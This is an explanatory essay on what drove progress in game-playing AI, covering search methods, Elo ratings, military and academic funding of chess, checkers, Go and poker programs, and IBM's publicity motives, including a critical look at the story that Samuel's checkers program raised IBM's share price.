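# What drives progress in game-playing AI: funding, commercial incentives and prestige

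## Game-playing programs and how their progress is measured

Game-playing programs choose moves in games such as chess, checkers, Go and poker. The field is almost as old as the electronic computer. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gave the first published account of how a computer might play the game. Shannon, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, called the question "perhaps of no practical importance" but hoped that answering it would help with other problems, such as routing telephone calls and making decisions in simplified military operations.

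By 2017 programs had beaten leading human players at checkers, chess and Go. Armies, universities, computer makers, toy companies, prize funds and unpaid enthusiasts all supported the work at various times. Accounts differ on which of them, if any, determined how fast the best programs gained playing strength.

The table lists some landmarks, most of the earlier ones taken from UC Irvine's *A brief history of computer game programs* (1997). The years for Shannon, Bernstein and AlphaZero are publication years; the others are years of a match or tournament.

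| Year | Game | Program | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Chess | Shannon's design (on paper) | Bell Telephone Laboratories |
| 1958 | Chess | Bernstein's program | IBM |
| 1963 | Checkers | Samuel's program | IBM |
| 1967 | Chess | Mac Hack VI | MIT |
| 1979 | Backgammon | BKG 9.8 | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 1988 | Chess | Deep Thought | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 1994 | Checkers | Chinook | University of Alberta |
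| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue | IBM |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo | DeepMind |
| 2017 | Chess, shogi, Go | AlphaZero | DeepMind |

### How a program chooses a move

A computer could in principle play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game, but Shannon calculated that there are too many lines to do this in practice. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

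Programs look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate which side is better off at the end of each line of play. Programmers call this tree search because moves branch out from the current position, replies branch out from those moves, and so on. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Shannon's example gave each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, took off half a point for each weak pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. It then subtracted Black's total from White's, so a positive number favours White.

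In his smallest worked example, White chooses between three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three possible replies to each, giving nine final positions, each with a score. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, which is +1 after A, −7 after B and −6 after C, so White should play A. Black has no reason to allow the other positions after B, even if one is very good for White. This is the minimax rule, which works back from the end of the tree, taking the minimum wherever Black chooses and the maximum wherever White chooses. A deeper search repeats the same two steps.

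Alpha-beta pruning lets a program examine fewer positions without ever changing its decision. Suppose the program has scored A at +1, and the first reply it examines to B scores −7. Black can now hold White to −7 or less after B, so B cannot be better than A, and the program skips the other two replies. If the first reply to C scores −6, it skips the remaining replies to C as well, and has examined five positions out of nine.

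Alpha-beta's saving over plain minimax grows quickly with depth. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives the formula for the best case. If every position offers W moves and the search goes D half-moves deep, plain minimax must score W^D final positions, while alpha-beta can manage with W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With Marsland's figure of about 35 moves per chess position and a depth of four half-moves, alpha-beta scores 2,449 positions instead of 1,500,625. The best case requires the program to try the best move first in every position. It cannot know that move in advance, so programmers put much effort into guessing a good order, for example by trying captures first.

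Two weaknesses remain. An evaluation made halfway through an exchange of queens is worthless, so programs extend the search until the captures are over. A program may also throw away pawns to push an inevitable loss beyond the depth of its search, a fault that programmers call the horizon effect. Faster hardware helps with both weaknesses and improves play generally. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a social history of the minimax method, stresses that each new generation of computers made minimax programs stronger without any new idea about chess.

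This method suited Go badly because Go offers far more moves at each turn. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, made Go programs much stronger, though not yet strong enough to beat the champions. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) explains that the search needs no evaluation function. The program repeats one cycle thousands of times. Starting from the current position, it follows moves that have done well so far, with some allowance for moves it has rarely tried. At the edge of its stored tree, it adds a new position, plays the game out from there with random or partly random moves, and records the result at every position it passed through. The tree therefore grows deepest where the moves look promising. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook by a researcher trained in minimax, describes the shock of a method that deliberately left moves out and still worked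 much better in Go.

The next step put a neural network in charge of the search. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that converts an input into an output; here the input is a board position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, whose network gives two outputs: a probability p for each legal move, and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both guide a Monte Carlo tree search, and v takes the place of the random play-out. At first the weights are random. The program then plays games against itself (self-play), and training adjusts the weights to reduce the quantity

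(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the estimate v matches the actual result z. The second is small when the network's move probabilities match π, the share of the search spent on each move. The last keeps the weights θ from growing too large. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network can learn from it, and a better network improves the next search. AlphaZero received the rules but no human games. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading chess program with a handmade evaluation function, and did not lose a game in their 100-game match.

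### What an Elo rating measures

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which the US Chess Federation adopted in the 1960s. It predicts a player's expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76, and so should take about 76 points from 100 games. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) explains that the 400 in the formula is the rating lead that corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where the constant K sets the size of the change. If K is 20, a player who draws against someone rated 200 points lower loses about five points.

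The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so if everybody improves equally, no rating changes. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, found what looks like a case of this among human players. They studied 3.9 million tournament games from 2015 to 2023, a period in which much stronger free engines became available for preparation. The share of draws, which are more common among stronger players, rose from about 24 to about 28 percent, while the distribution of ratings hardly moved. Judged by draws, a rating of 2000 after the change corresponded to 2144 before it. They could not observe who used engines, so the cause is an inference. Engine rating lists can partly correct for equal improvement in a way that human lists cannot, because an old version of a program, run on the same machine, plays as well as it ever did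 and can serve as a fixed point.

A rating of 3000 on one list does not necessarily equal 3000 on another. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, and computers have played too few games against officially rated humans to link the two pools accurately, according to *Giraffe* (2015), Matthew Lai's thesis on a self-taught chess program. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* describes several independent lists, of which the best established is the one the SSDF, the Swedish chess computer association, began in the 1980s. Test conditions differ between lists. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) is based on games with two hours for the first 40 moves, and names the processor of its latest test machine. CCRL, a list founded in 2005, uses faster games and does not let engines use their own opening books or calculate on the opponent's time, according to *Game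 Intelligence* (2023). An engine that gains more than its rivals from extra time will rank higher on the slower list.

Rating lists also use different statistical methods. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, a post on a computer chess forum, Larry Kaufman noted that CCRL and a similar list, CEGT, agree around 3500 but differ by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of strong amateurs. He blamed the software that each list uses to calculate ratings. That gap is as large as the one in the worked example above. Silver and colleagues remark that frequent draws compress the scale in top-level chess compared with shogi or Go, so a gain of 100 points does not necessarily represent the same advance in two games.

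### What counts as progress

"Progress" in this field can mean three things, and an incentive may advance one without the others.

The simplest measure of progress is playing strength, which is how well the best program plays on whatever machine its makers can get. Match results and ratings measure it directly. A sponsor can raise it immediately by buying a more powerful computer.

Running programs from different years on the same machine excludes gains from faster hardware, so any improvement must come from the programs themselves. This is the better measure of what programmers achieved, though the choice of machine can favor some programs over others. In their match, AlphaZero ran on four of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, while Stockfish ran on 64 threads of a conventional computer. There is no obvious way to equate the two. This measure also leaves out the hardware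 used for training, which for AlphaZero included 5,000 TPUs to generate self-play games.

Knowledge useful beyond the game is the hardest kind of progress to measure, because no rating list covers it. Measuring it requires tracing whether anybody used the methods elsewhere or understood something new because of them. Ensmenger argues that computer chess "ultimately produced little in terms of fundamental theoretical insights" while programs grew steadily stronger. He cites John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who compared computer chess to genetics research devoted to racing fruit flies. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of the creators of Deep Blue, told IEEE Spectrum, in *How Computer Chess Changed Programming*, that his team had solved the problem by engineering, without "digging into the essence of human intelligence."

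That verdict seems fair for minimax chess but too harsh for games in general. Ensmenger himself blames the method more than the game, and he wrote when Go programs still played at the level of advanced amateurs. Plaat credits Go with two paradigm shifts, and AlphaZero used one algorithm for three games. Playing strength does not measure how far such methods spread outside games.

### How an incentive could change the pace

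Money, publicity or the hope of a prize cannot make a program stronger by themselves. They have to change something that programmers work with.

Funding, commercial incentives and prestige may bring more people into game-playing AI. Minimax programs benefit from extra people because, as Ensmenger observes, their parts are largely independent and a newcomer can change the evaluation function without breaking the rest. But more people may also duplicate each other's work or keep their results secret from competitors, in which case the pace of progress increases proportionally less than the number of people.

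Developers may pay for more computation, either to search deeper during a game or to train a network beforehand. They may also use more data, such as records of master games, tables of openings and solved endgames. Self-play blurs the distinction between the two because the program uses computation to generate its own games as data.

An incentive may determine which game people work on. Ensmenger attributes the dominance of chess partly to its fame, its literature and its existing player ratings, advantages that Go lacked outside Asia. A prize for chess could speed up progress in chess and slow it in Go without changing the total effort. It could also steer researchers towards a game from which they learn less.

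Several kinds of evidence could show that support speeds up progress. Timing is the easiest to check, since a program's strength should rise faster after the support arrives than it did before. But sponsors like to back projects that are already succeeding, and computers were getting faster regardless of sponsorship. A rise after a grant is therefore weak evidence until it is compared with the earlier trend.

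Comparing chess with Go helps separate the effect of hardware from other causes of progress, since programs for both games could use the same generations of hardware. But the games are not equally hard for the same methods. Chess received more attention and has a smaller game tree, so incentives and difficulty explain its long lead over Go equally well. Changes within one game are more informative. Go was as difficult in 2006 as in 2016, so its difficulty cannot explain why programs improved when they did.

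Another way to test whether a sponsor matters is to see what happens after it leaves. If progress stops, the sponsor probably mattered; if it continues, other people, cheaper machines or accumulated knowledge were enough to sustain it. IBM dismantled Deep Blue after the 1997 match, and chess programs kept improving steadily for the next two decades, as Silver and colleagues note. Later progress evidently did not depend on IBM's money, but this does not show whether that money made the 1997 victory come sooner.

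## Military and academic funding

Until cheap microcomputers arrived in the late 1970s, a chess program needed a machine that almost no individual could afford. Computer makers owned some of these machines. Governments paid for many of the others, and also for the researchers who used them and the students they trained. The strongest argument that public money mattered is that many early programs could not have run without computers that governments had bought for other purposes.

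In the United States, early computers were often built for military purposes. The army ordered ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. It came too late for the Second World War, and its first task was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, as the historian Robert W. Seidel recounts. After 1946 the laboratories of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, developed more computers and used them for many kinds of physics. Once a laboratory had a computer, a chess program required little more than machine time and the attention of a few staff.

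British programmers had good ideas early but few good machines. *A Checkered Past* (2019), a master's thesis on game programs in Britain, draws on the papers of Christopher Strachey, who wrote a draughts (checkers) program in the early 1950s. In 1961 Strachey complained that inadequate computers had "more or less totally inhibited" work on programming in British universities. A year later his correspondent Donald Michie, a geneticist and former wartime codebreaker, said British computer chess lagged pathetically behind American work. By then, MIT undergraduates were writing chess programs for their theses.

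In 1961 Michie built his first learning machine, which learned to play noughts and crosses, from matchboxes and without a computer. Beads in the boxes stood for possible moves. After a win he added beads for the moves that had led to it, which made those moves more likely in later games, and after a loss he took beads away. This was an early case of reinforcement learning, in which the results of a system's actions change its later choices. In 1963 the Royal Society gave Michie "a few hundred pounds" for a small group at Edinburgh, and by 1966 he had a university department that aimed to build an intelligent robot and a program that could master chess.

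Lack of money seems to have held back British programs more than it did British ideas. The comparison is rough, though, because it relies on remarks by two men who wanted better facilities. And by 1964, after the powerful Atlas computer had come into service, Strachey thought Britain was not behind at all.

The thesis *A Checkered Past* argues that governments invested in game programmers because they expected military innovations from the games. Much of its evidence concerns the programmers' careers. Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, also worked part-time for the National Security Agency and chaired an advisory group for the Department of Defense. The thesis acknowledges that secrecy hides what he did there. His career shows that game programming and defence work had people in common, but it does not show that any agency funded a game program because it expected military innovations.

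Testing that claim requires knowing whether each program's sponsor wanted a game-playing machine or merely tolerated one on equipment meant for something else. This matters for the pace of progress because a sponsor that wants better chess may spend more when progress slows, while one that only tolerates chess has no reason to do so and may withdraw the computer when someone else needs it.

### Los Alamos chess

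After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission owned the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory in New Mexico, where the first atomic bombs had been designed. The head of the laboratory's Theoretical Division asked Nicholas Metropolis to set up a computing facility, according to *Metropolis, Monte Carlo, and the MANIAC* (Anderson, 1986), a physicist's memoir of early computing at Los Alamos. Metropolis and his engineers built MANIAC, which was running by the summer of 1952. Its uses included thermonuclear calculations, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MANIAC and Los Alamos Chess* (2023).

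In 1956 the mathematicians Paul Stein and Stanislaw Ulam and three colleagues programmed MANIAC to play a reduced form of chess. Their account, reprinted in the magazine Computers and Automation (1957), mentions no grant for the work. It describes a group of scientists, some of them amateur chess players, who wanted to know how well a machine could play if it compared only the two sides' material and number of available moves. They valued a pawn at eight legal moves and scaled the other pieces accordingly.

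MANIAC performed about 10,000 elementary operations per second, too few for ordinary chess. With 20 legal moves at each turn, two moves by each side give 20^4, or 160,000, possible sequences. Stein and Ulam therefore removed the bishops and used a six-by-six board. This roughly halved the number of legal moves at each turn, which cut the number of four-move sequences by a factor of about 2^4, or 16. MANIAC could then choose a move in about ten minutes, compared with more than an hour on the full board.

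The program played three games. In the first, it played itself. In the second, it lost to Martin Kruskal, a strong player from Princeton, even though he started without his queen. In the third, it beat a beginner who had learned chess a week earlier in order to play it.

Several details suggest that the laboratory tolerated this work rather than ordered it. The group did not use the fastest computer at Los Alamos. Anderson dates the arrival of MANIAC's successor to the same year, so the chess program ran on a machine the laboratory was already replacing. Edward Lasker, the chess player who sent the article to its first publisher, hoped that Ulam and Shannon would find "some spare time" to continue the work on a new computer at MIT.

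The choice of method also fits a project that nobody judged by its playing strength. Stein and Ulam considered storing several thousand typical positions with suggested continuations, which might have produced a better player, but rejected the idea mainly because it would reveal little about the structure of the game. They hoped experiments like theirs might eventually help explain how the brain works, and doubted that a machine would play master-level chess within ten or even twenty years.

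*A Checkered Past* speculates that Soviet competition spurred them on. They knew of a Russian chess program, but only from a short report in *Pravda* without technical details, and they credited Shannon's 1950 paper with an admirable description of what they were attempting. Rivalry may have added to the fun, but the evidence can be explained without it.

Anderson lists the chess program among ten notable scientific uses of MANIAC, alongside studies of particle scattering and the genetic code, and calls it "a highly amusing experience." Another use on the list, a study of functions applied repeatedly to their own results, began mainly from curiosity and later inspired important work on chaos. The laboratory evidently gave its scientists the freedom to try such things, which was a form of public support even though no budget line recorded it as money for chess.

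### RAND and MIT

Chess was closer to being official research at the RAND Corporation, a California institute that the US Air Force largely financed. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw worked there, and Herbert Simon collaborated with them from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Their 1958 chess program ran on RAND's computer.

Newell, Shaw and Simon explained their choice of chess by describing their program as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". As Ensmenger recounts, Newell and Simon insisted that a program should make good moves for the right reasons, so a machine that won by calculating far more than a person could would have failed their test. Their explanation differs from the obvious military reading of the work, which rests on a similarity between chess and the duels between fighters and bombers that RAND's analysts modelled. Both are zero-sum games,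 in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the minimax rule applies to both.

The Air Force funded research on how people solve difficult problems, and the researchers used chess as an example of such a problem. Among the early programs, this is the strongest case for counting chess as part of the funded work. Even here, the Air Force was paying for an explanation of thinking, so a stronger chess player would have been valuable only if it supplied one.

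In 1967, Richard Greenblatt's chess program Mac Hack VI, developed at MIT, became the first program to beat a human in an official tournament. Greenblatt wrote it on a computer belonging to MIT's artificial intelligence group, which was part of Project MAC. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded Project MAC, largely to develop time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. ARPA gave its main university laboratories wide freedom to choose their own projects. Chess was an acceptable topic for an artificial intelligence group, so Greenblatt did not have to persuade military officials or a grant committee that it was useful.

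ARPA's large investment in computing helped Greenblatt's chess program, Mac Hack, by supplying a fast computer and a community of skilled programmers. But the agency would have bought much the same equipment even if he had never worked on chess.

### Kronrod's computer time and Kaissa

The mathematician Alexander Kronrod and his colleagues worked at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, whose M-20 computer was one of the few machines of the time that could play something close to real chess. In the 1960s the institute's chess program played a match by telegraph against one from Stanford University, where John McCarthy worked.

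McCarthy (1990), in *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, credited Kronrod with the famous comparison between chess and the fruit fly *Drosophila*, a simple organism that geneticists use to study inheritance. McCarthy recalled that Kronrod may have used the phrase "as a defense against physicists" who resented the computer time he spent on a mere chess match. He dated this to "probably" 1966. Ensmenger gives the year as 1965 and tells the story without McCarthy's reservations, but the exact occasion is best treated as uncertain.

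If the recollection is right, Kronrod was defending work that the physics institute only tolerated, and he compared chess with fruit flies to justify computer time that physics research received without such an argument. He promised knowledge, much as Stein and Ulam had, and did not mention beating a champion. This suited an audience of physicists, who had little to gain from a stronger chess program.

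Members of the Moscow team later continued their work at another state institution, the Institute of Control Sciences, where they developed Kaissa, which won the first world championship for computer chess programs in 1974. The Soviet state therefore kept funding the work after it left the physics institute. In a publicly funded system, a scientist whose colleagues lost patience with a project could still find a computer at another institution.

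### ChipTest and Deep Thought

By the 1980s a small team could put much of a chess machine on a chip. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a chip that generated legal moves. He and other students built it into ChipTest and then Deep Thought. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament.

The students who built Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon worked outside the university's established chess project, Hans Berliner's HiTech. They had their chip made through MOSIS, which produced small batches of chips cheaply for universities by putting many designs on one wafer. The Pentagon's research agency had set up MOSIS to support chip design in general. Public money therefore reached Deep Thought mostly through the university, its students and MOSIS.

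A chess chip made by a few university students is a strong example of how public support can speed up a project that no agency has chosen. The students could hardly have made the chip without cheap fabrication, and their team needed little money specifically for chess to overtake an established project at the same university. IBM hired key members of the team in 1989 and from then on paid for the work that led to Deep Blue.

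The table lists these cases. Its last column is a judgement about the sponsor's aim, based on the purpose of the sponsor or institution and how the programmers justified their work.

| Program | Source of money | What the money was for | Status of chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos chess, 1956 | Atomic Energy Commission | Nuclear weapons and physics | Tolerated |
| Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958 | US Air Force, through RAND | Research, including work on problem solving | Accepted as a means of studying thought |
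| Mac Hack VI, 1967 | ARPA, through Project MAC | Time-sharing and artificial intelligence | Permitted within a broad program |
| Moscow program, 1960s | Soviet state, through a physics institute | Physics | Tolerated, reportedly with complaints |
| Kaissa, 1974 | Soviet state, through the Institute of Control Sciences | Research on control and computing | Probably permitted within a broad program |
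| ChipTest and Deep Thought, 1985–1989 | Carnegie Mellon and a Pentagon-backed chip service | Education, computer science and chip design | Student side project |

Kaissa is the least certain case, since a state institute may have valued a world title for its own sake. The other sponsors were not mainly trying to produce a strong chess player. Public money still greatly affected the pace of progress, because minimax programs play better on faster computers and governments kept paying for faster computers. But governments decided how much to spend based on the needs of weapons, physics and computing, so slow progress in chess gave them no reason to spend more.

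### When sponsors lost patience

The best-known official attack on game programs came from Britain. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded Michie's department, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence. According to *A Checkered Past*, the council was concerned because Michie and his co-founders in Edinburgh had fallen out over the aims of their research, and because proposals in the field were getting, in the council's view, "very big".

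Lighthill's report, which the council published in 1973, divided the field into three areas. He had few objections to advanced automation or to computer studies of the nervous system, but he doubted that the third area, intelligent machines or robots, was a useful science connecting the other two. He cited chess as an example of disappointing results. After some 25 years of work, he wrote, the best programs played only at the level of an experienced amateur in an English county club, and masters beat them easily. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the growth in lines of play that Shannon had calculated in 1950.

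Lighthill was right about the level of play. *A Checkered Past* adds that he correctly identified a decade of stagnation, but that is harder to accept, because in 1967 Mac Hack became the first program to beat a human in an official tournament. Lighthill's comparison with masters measured how far programs still had to go, not whether they were improving. Deep Blue beat the world champion 24 years after his report appeared.

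*A Checkered Past* says the report led to large cuts at British universities and estimates that it set British research back by a decade. Ensmenger describes a reduction in funding worldwide but dates the report to the late 1970s, several years too late, so the worldwide effect is less well established than the British one. The role of chess is also hard to separate from that of the quarrels in Edinburgh and the wider criticism of robots. Michie had promised a great deal in both chess and robotics, and the council was faced with both disappointments at the same time.

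The cuts may even have raised the standing of chess. Ensmenger argues that tournaments were particularly useful to researchers when funding was reduced because they publicly demonstrated steady progress. Research on language or reasoning had no comparable demonstration. Sponsors' scepticism about artificial intelligence could therefore push researchers towards chess, where progress was easiest to measure.

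The belief that there was nothing left to do in checkers hurt research on the game. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook checkers project at the University of Alberta, applied to Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council for money to study artificial intelligence through checkers, but the council turned him down. In an extract from his 1997 book in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Schaeffer recalls meeting a council member at a conference in 1992 and asking why. The answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

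Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a much-publicized game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a good local player whom IBM presented as one of the country's best. Four years later, it lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship.

Schaeffer's story is a disappointed applicant's memory of one spoken reply, so it does not establish the council's formal grounds. But the misconception did appear in print. Schaeffer collected examples from the 1960s and 1970s, including a 1979 claim in the magazine *Omni* that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years earlier. His page also says that researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years, though it quotes a 1980 article about a strong checkers program from Duke University.

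A project can therefore lose funding because of a false report of success, just as it can after a failure. The refusal may have delayed Chinook, but Schaeffer kept his post at a public university, and his public salary let him continue. Chinook played for the world title in 1992 and won it in 1994.

### Public money for Go and poker

Later public support went more directly to research on games as problems in artificial intelligence. Researchers at French public institutions did much to develop the Monte Carlo methods that transformed computer Go. In 2006 Rémi Coulom of the University of Lille introduced Monte Carlo tree search in his program Crazy Stone. Sylvain Gelly and colleagues at the University of Paris-Sud and INRIA, the French national institute for computing research, developed another leading program, MoGo.

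MoGo drew on a rule that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári had proposed the same year for a general question: how should one divide a limited number of trials between options of unknown value? At each position, the rule picks the move with the highest

average result + c√(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has won 60 percent of 80 trials, and move B has won 55 percent of 20. A scores about 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B about 0.55 + 0.48 = 1.03, so the search tries B next, although A has the higher win rate.

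This formula is not specific to Go, so researchers at public institutions could justify working on it as a contribution to decision-making in general, with Go as a demanding test. Chess programmers of the 1960s had justified their work in a similar way, but in Go the method that improved play most could also be used on other problems.

Poker had an even better claim to wider use, because players must act without seeing their opponents' cards. The University of Alberta's poker group had support from the province and from the same federal council that had refused Schaeffer's checkers request, so that refusal did not reflect a general objection to games. In 2007 the group introduced counterfactual regret minimization. A program using this method plays against itself and keeps a running total of how much better each option would have done than the program's actual play. This total is the option's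 regret, R. The next time the program faces the same decision, it chooses option a with probability

p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0)

where the sum covers all the options b. If the totals are 6 for raising, 2 for calling and −3 for folding, the program raises three times in four, calls once in four and does not fold. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its strategies over many rounds approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run.

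At Carnegie Mellon, Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown used a form of this method in Libratus, which beat four leading poker professionals in January 2017. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, had funded Sandholm's research on games for years. By the time he and Brown published their account of Libratus later that year, the Army Research Office was also funding them. Civilian agencies in Canada and the United States had already supported this line of research for more than a decade.

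The methods gained a direct military customer only in 2018, when Strategy Robot, a company Sandholm had founded to apply them to defence, obtained a US Army contract. The Army was buying a method that had already beaten professional poker players, whereas the chess researchers at Los Alamos had borrowed a computer that the military had needed first.

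## Company laboratories and the publicity value of games

Computer makers, unlike armies and research councils, had a reason to fund game programs as advertising. In the 1950s they were selling to businesses that had never owned a computer. Few managers could judge a machine by its specifications, but anyone could understand a win at checkers or chess. These demonstrations were also cheap for manufacturers, which already owned the computers and employed people who could program them.

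If publicity drove company support for game-playing AI, a company would have spent most before a public contest, preferred games with famous champions, and lost interest soon after winning, since beating the same champion again makes much less news. IBM is the best test case because it supported game programs, on and off, from the 1950s to the 2010s.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel had publicity in mind before he joined IBM. In the late 1940s he was helping to design a computer at the University of Illinois, but the project was running out of money. According to *A Checkered Past*, somebody suggested adding something showy to attract attention and funds. In their obituary *Arthur Samuel*, McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990) wrote that while at Illinois he conceived the idea of a checkers program that could beat the world champion and demonstrate the power of electronic computers.

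Samuel moved to IBM in 1949. In his 1959 article, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he wrote that his first program was working in 1952 and the first version that could learn in 1955. He said he had worked on the subject in his spare time, and he thanked the machine room operators for playing the computer "at all hours of the day and night."

Arthur Samuel got much of his computer time on machines that IBM had not yet delivered. *A Checkered Past* quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who described computers in a row playing checkers from midnight to eight in the morning, as a test before they went out to do accounting and inventory control. This time cost IBM very little, and the program was a demanding test of new hardware.

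IBM also got better computers out of the work. McCarthy and Feigenbaum credited Samuel with the logical instructions in the company's early machines, which other makers soon adopted. He had a use for them in his checkers program, which stored a position as a few computer words, with one bit for each of the 32 playing squares. The program used four instructions to check the whole board at once for pieces that could move forward to the right. It shifted the pattern of empty squares by four places and combined it with the pattern of its own pieces.

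The program used minimax and learned in two ways. First, it stored positions from earlier games with their scores. If it had scored a position by looking three half-moves ahead, and later met that position at the end of another search of the same depth, the stored score gave it the benefit of looking six half-moves ahead. Second, it adjusted the weights in its scoring formula. It scored a position directly, scored it again by searching ahead, and changed the weights to reduce the difference, which it treated as an error in the formula. One copy of the program did this while playing against a second copy whose formula stayed fixed during the game. Over 42 games, the learning copy made 1,039 sets of adjustments.

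Samuel also checked its judgement against published games between masters, using the measure

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

L is the number of legal moves the program rated below the master's move, and H is the number it rated above. If it rated six moves below and one above, C would be 5/7, or about 0.71. A program that always preferred the master's move would score 1.

Samuel reported that a program could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who wrote it. He wrote that he had "consistently resisted" the temptation to strengthen his program with standard openings, which a company that wanted only an impressive opponent would have added. IBM let him choose the method that taught him more about learning, probably because the work cost so little that nobody had to insist on a result.

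IBM's publicity overstated how well Samuel's program played in its 1962 win over Robert Nealey. In the extract on the University of Alberta's page, Schaeffer reports that his own program, Chinook, evaluated the game as a draw until Nealey made a bad mistake, and that Samuel's program later gave Nealey another chance to draw. Nealey won a six-game rematch by post, with one win and five draws. IBM sponsored the 1966 world championship match on condition that the two players also face Samuel's program, which lost eight games to them. Samuel retired from IBM that year and continued his work at Stanford. He was in his mid-sixties, so his departure is weak evidence that the company had lost interest.

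### Did checkers raise IBM's share price?

The most quoted evidence for the publicity value of games is a remark by Thomas J. Watson Sr., who built up IBM. Shortly before a demonstration of Samuel's program, he is supposed to have predicted that the demonstration would raise the company's share price by 15 points ($15). The earliest traceable version is in McCarthy and Feigenbaum's 1990 obituary of Samuel, which adds only "It did" and gives no date, price or source.

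IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, which draws on a 1991 obituary, and Stanford University's *Professor Arthur Samuel* repeat the story in nearly the same words, so neither independently confirms it. In 1997 Schaeffer connected the story with the program's television appearance on February 24, 1956, and added that Watson had arranged a showing for shareholders. In 2019 *A Checkered Past* added that the shares had risen "overnight."

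These details are inconsistent. McCarthy and Feigenbaum connected the remark with the IBM 701, but Samuel had rewritten his program for the 704 by 1954. Schaeffer called Watson the president of IBM, but Watson's son held that post by 1956. February 24 was a Friday, and the New York Stock Exchange no longer opened on Saturdays, so nobody could have seen an overnight rise before Monday. The obituary is also unreliable on IBM's publicity in general. It describes Nealey as the Connecticut champion and fourth in the national ranking, but by Schaeffer's account he first won the state title in 1966.

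A rise of 15 points would not have been remarkable for IBM. Time's *Wall Street*, a report on the company's 1957 share issue, gives a price of $332 before the offering, so 15 points would be about 4.5 percent. According to the same report, a share that cost $122.75 in 1925 had grown through splits and stock dividends into holdings worth $20,109, an average growth of about 17 percent a year. At that rate, a $332 share would gain 15 points in a little over three months.

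Comparing the stock's daily prices for February and March 1956 with the rest of the market would show whether the stock rose. The Commercial and Financial Chronicle's *Monthly Range of Prices on the New York Stock Exchange* (1956) covers every stock on the exchange, but only for 1955, and monthly highs and lows are too coarse to isolate the effect of one broadcast.

Watson may well have made the remark. McCarthy and Feigenbaum were Samuel's colleagues at Stanford and could have heard about it from him. But no published evidence links the broadcast to a rise in the shares, and IBM did not act as if such publicity would raise its share price. *A Checkered Past* describes the company as reluctant to discuss artificial intelligence publicly because it wanted customers to see computers as helpers, not rivals. *Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory book, says Watson withheld support from the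 checkers program out of concern for IBM's image.

### Bernstein's chess program and the stockholders

Alex Bernstein, a mathematician at IBM, and three colleagues described their chess program for the IBM 704 in 1958. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a company history, presents the program as the first complete chess program and gives the computer's speed as 42,000 instructions per second. To save time, the program considered only seven plausible moves at each turn. It looked four half-moves ahead, so it had at most 2,401 (7^4) final positions to score, and it took about eight minutes to choose a move.

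IBM's official reason for giving Bernstein time on an expensive computer was that it hoped to convince business people that computers could solve problems as difficult as their own, according to a passage reproduced in Chessprogramming wiki's *IBM 704*. The same passage describes an attempt to get pictures into *Life* magazine. Bobby Fischer's fee was apparently $2,500, so the organizers instead paid Bernstein and the chess player Edward Lasker a dollar each and rented an antique ivory chess set. The photographs failed and the organizers had to rent the set again, which brought the total above Fischer's fee, and *Life* never printed the pictures.

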